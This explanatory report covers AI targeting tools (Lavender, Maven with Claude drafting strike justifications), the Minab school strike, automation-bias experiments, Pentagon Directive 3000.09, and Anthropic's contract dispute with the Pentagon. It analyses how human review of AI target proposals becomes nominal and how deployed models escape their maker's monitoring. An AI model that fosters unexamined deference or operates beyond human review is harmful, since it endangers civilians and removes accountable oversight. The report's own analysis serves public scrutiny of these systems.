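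All this comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had first-hand involvement with the systems, according to the +972 text as reposted by Progressive Hub. All six were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify what they said. The Guardian's report, published the same day, drew on the same officers, so it does not independently confirm their account. They are good witnesses to how they and their colleagues worked, but weaker ones to how the whole army did. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own habit.

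### What the Israeli military says

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military denied the central claim on the day of publication, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. The military's longer statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. Four days later, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information ahead of operations, according to UPI (2024).

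Both sides therefore accept that the software exists and that it gathers information about suspected militants. They disagree about whether officers treated its output as a target list and how carefully they checked it. Some of this disagreement may not be real, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. But the military's statement that it does not use AI to identify operatives is hard to reconcile with a system that scores people on how much they resemble operatives, unless "identify" means only the final human judgement.

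Later work has not settled this. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding concerns the tools' inputs, not how long officers spent on each target. An analyst at RUSI, a London defence institute, had earlier assumed a more limited role for The Gospel. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he wrote that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. He judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but added that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and a 10% error rate remain allegations, though they are detailed and come from people in a position to know.

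### How long a real check takes

If the officers' account is right, the people reviewing Lavender's recommendations had only nominal control, because they lacked both the time and the information to judge each target.

Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,167 hours at 10 minutes each. Ten reviewers working 12 hours a day would finish in under two days at the faster pace and in just over seven weeks at the slower one. The 10-minute figure is only illustrative, and properly examining whether someone belongs to an armed group could take much longer.

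With 100 reviewers, however, the 10-minute check would take about five days. A large army could find those people if it thought the result was worth the effort. The officers told +972 that they checked so little because the list was so long and most of the people on it had so little military importance. But a mistake does the same harm to a person on the list and his family whatever his rank.

An error rate of 10% also discourages checking. If reviewers spend 10 minutes on each name and catch every mistake, they find an average of one wrongly marked person per 100 minutes of work. A reviewer under pressure to produce targets will be tempted to see checking as a waste of time, even though it would remove about 3,700 people from a list of 37,000.

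### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven has grown well beyond its original task. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence on one screen. It classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

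The United States used Maven at scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

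A careful check was still possible at this pace. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, which 14 people could cover in one 12-hour shift. Planners may have prepared many of the targets well before the war, so the number of strikes in a day doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target.

Maven may affect the quality of the human check more than its length. Military Times reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, which is built into the system, ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reports, however, that Claude does not directly create targets. A lawyer who reads such a draft can still reject the strike, but he starts with an argument for it and has to find the reasons against it himself.

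### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

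The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a wall separated the two, but the US target database still listed the building as a military site. An analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the target database, The Decoder reports. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, later created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to CNN's reporting in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

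Former military officials told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame because people had maintained the database. Later reports suggest this explanation is too simple. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first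 assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the attack. Its reply is compatible with Bloomberg's account. If the staff relied on the software for a check that Palantir says the software was never meant to do, nobody was doing that check, even though a person approved the target and the software worked as designed.

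The CNN and Bloomberg reports are harder to reconcile, because staff who expected the software to warn them should have noticed warnings. The reports may describe different people, since CNN's sources spoke of senior officials and Bloomberg's of Central Command personnel. The alerts may also have covered only a record's age, while staff expected Maven to detect that newer images contradicted the record.

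In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the attack reckless and a war crime. If its account is right, the old database entry was not the only bad information behind the strike.

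None of these reports shows that software decided by itself to attack the school. The evidence best supports the conclusion that people hurriedly approved a target based on a false record, and that some of them trusted Maven to catch the kind of error it missed. That conclusion could still change, because it relies heavily on unnamed officials and the Pentagon's own report was still unpublished in October 2026. The report had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon was planning to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest.

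Minab shows that control can be nominal even when the reviewer has enough time. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading the target file would have found the same description of a naval facility. Semafor's sources said that reviewers had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared current satellite images with older ones. The missing information was public, since the school had its own website. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. By that standard, approval based on the file alone isn't enough if the attacker can reasonably check other sources.

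### Why people accept a wrong answer

A reviewer with enough time and good information may still defer to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After answering once, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers compared how often people switched and how this varied with their knowledge of AI.

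In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the way the AI system was described also made a difference. This suggests that a short introduction to targeting software could leave army officers more trusting of it than no introduction would.

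In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to a decision to kill. Participants tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed with them at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and they did considerably worse than if they had kept their first answers.

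These participants were members of the public or laboratory volunteers with no training in intelligence work, and nobody's life was at stake. Professional analysts might resist bad advice better, but unlike the participants, they face commanders who want targets quickly. The reported behaviour of the Central Command staff suggests that professionals can also trust a machine too much. Their error was less visible than following bad advice, as the participants did, because the staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

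### Whether software can improve the check

Defenders of targeting software reply that the same technology could have saved the school. A program can compare every entry in a target database with recent satellite images, maps and websites, which no staff could do by hand for thousands of sites. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies. According to the Hindustan Times, Palantir built tools after the Minab strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

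This is a good argument, and some figures for Maven show how the benefit could arise. Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The current version may be much better, but even the old one could have helped. If the software and the analyst made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong in only about 6% of cases (0.40 × 0.16). In about 43% of cases exactly one would be right, and a second analyst could review those disagreements.

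The gain depends on the analyst judging before seeing the software's answer. An analyst's accuracy drops from 84% to 60% if they simply adopt that answer. The gain also shrinks if the analyst and the software work from the same faulty record, as they apparently did at Minab.

An army could test whether the software helps reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in a practice target list, such as a school recorded as a barracks. It would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the software and give both groups the same amount of time. The trial should count both the planted errors each group catches and the valid targets it wrongly rejects, because a program that flags everything is useless. If reviewers catch half the errors alone and 70% with the software, about 90 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

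A good result in a trial would not be enough, because in CNN's account the warnings about Iran appeared and officials bypassed them. An army would also need to record how often a warning led someone to verify a target again, who overrode the other warnings, and why. Independent investigators could then compare those records with what the strikes hit. If reviewers almost never reject a proposal while investigators keep finding wrong targets, the reviewers' control is nominal, regardless of what the software can do.

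### The planned network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to NDTV, Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described them as an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. A Pentagon official added that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April envisaged future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

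The Hoover essay describes a military AI agent as a decision-support system that can arrange a complex series of tasks to serve a broader human intention. Such an agent need not fire weapons. In the essay's example, an agent ordered to establish air superiority works out the steps and controls many other systems.

Such a network could still change what a person approves. With Lavender or Maven, the reviewer has a proposed target and can at least ask where it came from. In a network, one agent might find the site, a second confirm it, a third choose the weapon and a fourth write the justification. If they all draw on the same database, their agreement adds no evidence, but it may look to a reviewer like four separate confirmations. An agent that only looked for reasons not to strike, using sources the others had not used, would be more useful. Stanley's statement does not specify whether the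 network will include such an agent, or how many proposals each person will have to review.

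## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 explains how the armed services can get an autonomous weapon approved. It does not ban these weapons, as some people believe, or require a human in the loop. Pentagon officials can still point to it when they promise that people will stay in charge of weapons. An unnamed official did so in June 2026, claiming in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop.

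Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It governs how the Defense Department designs, buys, tests and uses weapons, but does not bind the CIA or the police.

### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the last published version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The Pentagon's definition is close to the Red Cross's and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (a "human on the loop").

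A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a single vehicle or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. Target lock is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find "armoured vehicles in this square" is autonomous.

Homing munitions that find their target after launch are harder to classify. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets, so the category depends on how people use the weapon as well as on what its software can do. A US drone used like the one in Zaporizhzhia might qualify if its operator had selected the petrol station's propane tanks beforehand and no other tanks were nearby, even though nobody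 could watch its approach or call it off.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that both kinds of weapon allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not define "appropriate", set a minimum time for a decision or limit how many weapons one person may supervise. A commander can exercise judgement before launch by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, and then take no further part in the attack.

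According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew shooting down missiles over open water has less to weigh, and much less time, than a unit searching a town for vehicles. But a standard that adapts to every situation is also hard to fail. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter, though Just Security considers it equally ambiguous.

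The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Its controls must show operators what they have to do and what the system will do. The services must test it against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

On paper, Ukraine's reported rule is stricter than the Pentagon's because it requires a person to help identify and confirm each target. The Pentagon's rule would allow an attack like the one near Bakhmut if senior officials had approved the weapon. Because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's demand that AI companies permit "all lawful uses" of their models could cover their use in such weapons.

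### One drone, reviewed twice

Suppose the Army wants a small attack drone with a camera, an onboard computer and a range of 40 kilometres.

In the first design, an operator watches the video and marks a lorry, and target lock steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. This is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it needs no senior review. The Army should document why the drone needs no such review before formal development and again before putting it into operational use. It must still test the drone, train its operators and get a legal review.

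The Army then installs software that searches a grid square for armoured vehicles and attacks what it finds. The airframe and warhead stay the same, but the drone now counts as an autonomous modification of an existing weapon. A flow chart in the directive takes the Army through the possible exemptions:

- Is the drone only semi-autonomous? No, because nobody has selected a particular vehicle or formation.
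- Does an operator supervise it while it defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle against incoming objects? No, it is an attack drone.
- Does an operator supervise it while it defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel? No, for the same reason.
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does? No, it explodes.

The drone therefore needs a senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. They check seven points, including the scope for human judgement, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. In a second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The Army must then show, for instance, that it has tested the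 drone under realistic conditions and can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

Jamming would cause the most trouble in this review. If the drone can't complete its attack within the set time and area, it must break off or request instructions from an operator, and jamming would block the request. A version with no radio, like Russia's later V2U, would need a reliable way to abort by itself. If the Army later wanted to use an approved drone against different targets or in a very different environment, it would probably have to repeat the review.

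The software could also search the square, propose a vehicle, and wait for the operator to approve the attack. That drone would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. If it would attack unless the operator cancelled, it would be autonomous. Changing one software setting could be enough to move the drone from one category to the other.

Just Security discusses the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously, so such a drone may qualify even though it could do more than its users allow. Commanders need approval to use an exempted weapon autonomously or to modify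 it to be autonomous, but this rule does not make the change technically difficult.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the whole senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any official who takes part in it. The service must still test the weapon, obtain a legal review and allow for human judgement, but nobody at the top of the department then has to verify that it has done so. A service would be most likely to want an autonomous weapon quickly during a war, which is also when it could most easily show an urgent need.

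### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The official announcement of the 2023 version, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributed the update to advances in technology, changes in the Pentagon's structure and a different security environment, but said the core of the policy was unchanged. A comparison with the 2012 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), mostly supports this. The phrase about human judgement and the system of two senior reviews are the same, although the policy's details changed.

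| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start selecting its own targets | No separate clause |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select people as targets | Adds those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels; limited to equipment as targets |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | States no such exception, though a separate clause still requires legal reviews |
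| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Artificial intelligence | No specific rules in the policy or review sections | Must follow the Pentagon's AI ethical principles |

Removing the clause on lost links probably matters less than it seems, though it looks like the most serious omission because jamming is the main reason armies want autonomy. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it would need a senior review under the 2023 text. It would also have needed one under the 2012 text, because it would have fallen outside the exemption. But the old clause stated directly what the drone must not do, and engineers now have to work that out from the definitions.

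The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is a real expansion. In 2012, the argument for letting a defensive weapon fire by itself was that people on a ship or base might die before an operator could react. The 2023 version also lets weapons fire by themselves to protect a robot boat with nobody aboard. An operator must still supervise, and the weapon may select only equipment as targets, though equipment can have people inside it.

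The update also made some requirements stricter. It limits where an attack may take place as well as how long it may last, and requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. It also set up a working group to advise the military services on whether a weapon needs review. Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiment on automation bias came out in 2024, was responsible for the update as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technologies.

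### The order to rewrite it

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but unpublished. According to Bloomberg's report, which NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future includes a warning that fast-moving wars and enemies' own use of AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

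The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war whatever automated tools they use. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. The chapter about the future shows that the people who write the Pentagon's procedures now regard full autonomy as something the United States might need, not just something its enemies might build. The chapter does not authorise any weapon, and the senior review still applies.

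On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and requested answers by 26 June. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgement. He also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether it had briefed its allies (U.S. Senate, 2026). Another question was whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that a host country would close its bases to US forces. Gallego's questions gave the Pentagon self-interested reasons to keep rules on autonomy, which are usually discussed as a protection for civilians.

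The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, so any changes are unknown. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the text and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Withholding it would break with past practice, since the Pentagon cleared both earlier versions for public release. As far as the public record shows, the 2023 version is still in force.

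The Pentagon has told critics that nothing important will change. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This promise is stronger than anything in the directive but less precise, because the official did not explain which decisions are critical. As in Ukraine, the claim about commanders could remain true under full autonomy, because choosing a grid square is also a decision.

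### What a new version could fix

Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions more than a new approach. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one as members of the group that a person selected. If they may, software has to work out which tanks belonged to the formation, and it could easily pick one that didn't.

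A new version could address this with a time limit, a maximum search area, or a rule requiring a new human decision if the group breaks up. The last is the safest but the hardest to follow when communications are jammed. Without such a limit, a military service could avoid the senior review by describing a wide search for tanks as an attack on one formation.

Just Security is less convincing when it interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, because the text would allow one that passed both reviews. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed such a weapon, but the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the results of its reviews, so outsiders can't tell how many weapons have passed or failed.

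The larger gap concerns software that is not part of a weapon. Just Security points out that autonomy may come to lie in a network of many weapons, with AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and that the directive's definitions don't fit such an arrangement well. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it covers software that suggests targets to an operator when that software is part of a drone's system, but may not cover software that does the same work in a headquarters, as Maven does.

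Extending the directive to such software would subject it to the rules on testing, training and controls, but would not by itself require senior officials to approve it. If a person still selected each target, the software would presumably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from that approval. Under one of the rules, a weapon's controls should make clear which tasks fall to the operator and which to the system. This addresses the reported confusion before the Minab school strike over whether Maven was checking the intelligence. The extension would also mean more testing for every new version of software that changes often, and somebody would have to decide how to distinguish targeting software from ordinary office software.

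NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill uses the directive's phrase without defining it, so it would not settle what a person has to do. But a law would be more permanent than the directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite. Horowitz was not especially worried about the update to the directive, but thought Congress could make a difference by passing a law on the human role. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any policy on this technology to be out of date within six months.

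### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

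It is unclear how much of this needs new legislation. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law and then notify Congress, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. If Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo.

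The word "autonomous" in the command's name covers a lot of equipment that people control remotely. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly, and most such systems today have remote pilots. The plan does not change Directive 3000.09, which applies to every command in the department.

The command could still weaken the rule in practice, because the Pentagon would be building staff and careers around fielding more drones. The Senate's version of the plan would also give the command authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review, so an organisation whose success depends on rapid fielding would help judge whether its own weapons were ready. But a single command with specialist staff might understand the weapons better than dozens of scattered offices do, and Congress would know whom to question after an accident.

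### How much slow fielding has done

The directive may have had little to stop so far, because the US military has been slow to adopt AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, examines the reasons, using autonomous drones as its main example. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defence industry and the Ukrainian forces. He sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and oversight. He discusses Directive 3000.09 only under oversight, where he calls it "loose by design".

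His best evidence is the Replicator programme. In 2023 the Biden administration promised several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The money came through the individual services, which insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

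Technical limits also favour human control. Steckler reports that the best object-detection software performs about 30% worse on the kind of computer a drone can carry than its laboratory version does. The first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, compared drones on ease of use and speed of production. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone, a type that keeps its pilot connected until impact, finished more than ten points ahead of the next entry.

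None of Steckler's examples is a finished autonomous weapon that failed the senior review. If the directive had been the main obstacle, companies or officers would probably have complained about such a case. The absence of one is only moderate evidence that the directive wasn't the main obstacle, since the reviews are not public and Steckler was studying adoption in general. The directive may also influence weapons earlier, at the design stage. Companies have a good reason to design drones that leave target selection to a person, because their customers then avoid two rounds of approval by senior officials. This effect would not show up as a delay or a rejection. It could explain Anduril's restraint with the Altius, but the company could equally have held back because it did not yet trust its software.

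Slow fielding has probably done more than the directive to keep small US attack drones under human control, though the directive has given designers another reason to leave the choice of target to a person. The United States has at least some of the technology, since an American company makes the Hornet drone that Ukraine uses.

Slowness is also not a dependable safeguard. SpektreWorks won a contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Steckler expects a major war with a country like China to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles first, while technical and industrial ones would last longer. Such a war would also make the directive's waiver easier to justify.

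The Pentagon is already removing some obstacles, including parts of the testing system that the directive relies on. Under the directive, the testing office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and evaluates whether those it oversees have met them. Steckler reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of almost 74% to that office's staff and 80% to its budget. The directive still requires testing, but far fewer people are there to carry it out. Steckler thinks such cuts could slow adoption, because soldiers avoid weapons they don't trust. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

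Another order affects weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these would not need a senior review to select their own targets if they defended a base or a ship under an operator's supervision, so ordinary safety and legal reviews would be the main checks before fielding. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the services to finish the legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information and to repeat safety reviews only after a material change, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must now sign an explanation, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

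## Anthropic's two contract limits and the Pentagon

The Pentagon needs a supplier's agreement to change a contract, though it can change its own directive alone. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the language model Claude, to drop its remaining limits on military use. Anthropic kept two. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and turned to its competitors. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning one case and losing the other.

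### What the contract ruled out

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

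Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which most press reports call fully autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how such warfare could work with Claude, which would identify an object as a military target, determine that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike. A weapon that did this would fit the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon.

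The limit on weapons is narrow. Claude's reported work inside Maven seems compatible with it as long as a person decides on each strike, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The limit keeps Claude from launching an attack but doesn't stop a reviewer from approving Claude's proposals without examining them.

For most of this period the Pentagon did not regard the limits as dangerous. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

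### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services.

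This clause replaces the supplier's limits with whatever the law requires at the time. That gives the Pentagon wide latitude on autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09 permits them after a senior review and the Pentagon can change the directive. On surveillance, Amodei argued in his emails to the Pentagon that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that may lawfully read one person's public posts could have a model read and cross-reference the posts of millions. Each step might be legal even though nobody considered surveillance on that scale when writing the law.

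Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts from December until early March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat Claude as both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

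Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two procurement laws. The Pentagon had never before publicly declared an American company a supply-chain risk under such a law, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*.

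On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in the memo that justified the designation, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Who should judge the use

Anthropic's two limits have different justifications. The company argues that Claude is too unreliable to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that it knows best where its models fail. Better models could make this argument obsolete. Its objection to mass surveillance is also partly about reliability, because Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But the company also opposes such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A more capable model would make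 that violation worse.

Unreliability is a good reason for a supplier to warn its customer, but less clearly a reason for the supplier to make the final decision. The Pentagon can run its own tests and knows more about the conditions in which it would use a weapon. Anthropic answered that it did not want to provide a product for a use it considered unsafe, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

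The Pentagon holds that private companies should not constrain military action. Officials answer to an elected president, while a company's managers answer to its owners. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. If so, the two sides disagreed about who has the authority to decide, not about any planned weapon. For Anthropic, a stated intention is a weak substitute for a contract clause, because the next secretary may have other intentions.

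Michael gave the most concrete example of the problem with a supplier's limit. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack could not wait for that call. Lin treated the same conversation as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an exception that requires a phone call is more flexible than a flat ban but makes the company part of an urgent decision.

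The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

This is a strong argument for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does much less to justify Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, which would have barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude to do its accounts.

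### Whether Anthropic could enforce its limits

The two courts described the limits in ways that seem incompatible. Lin described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic delivers a finished model that doesn't change afterward, and the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't access the scores, and the software that records them can't intervene.

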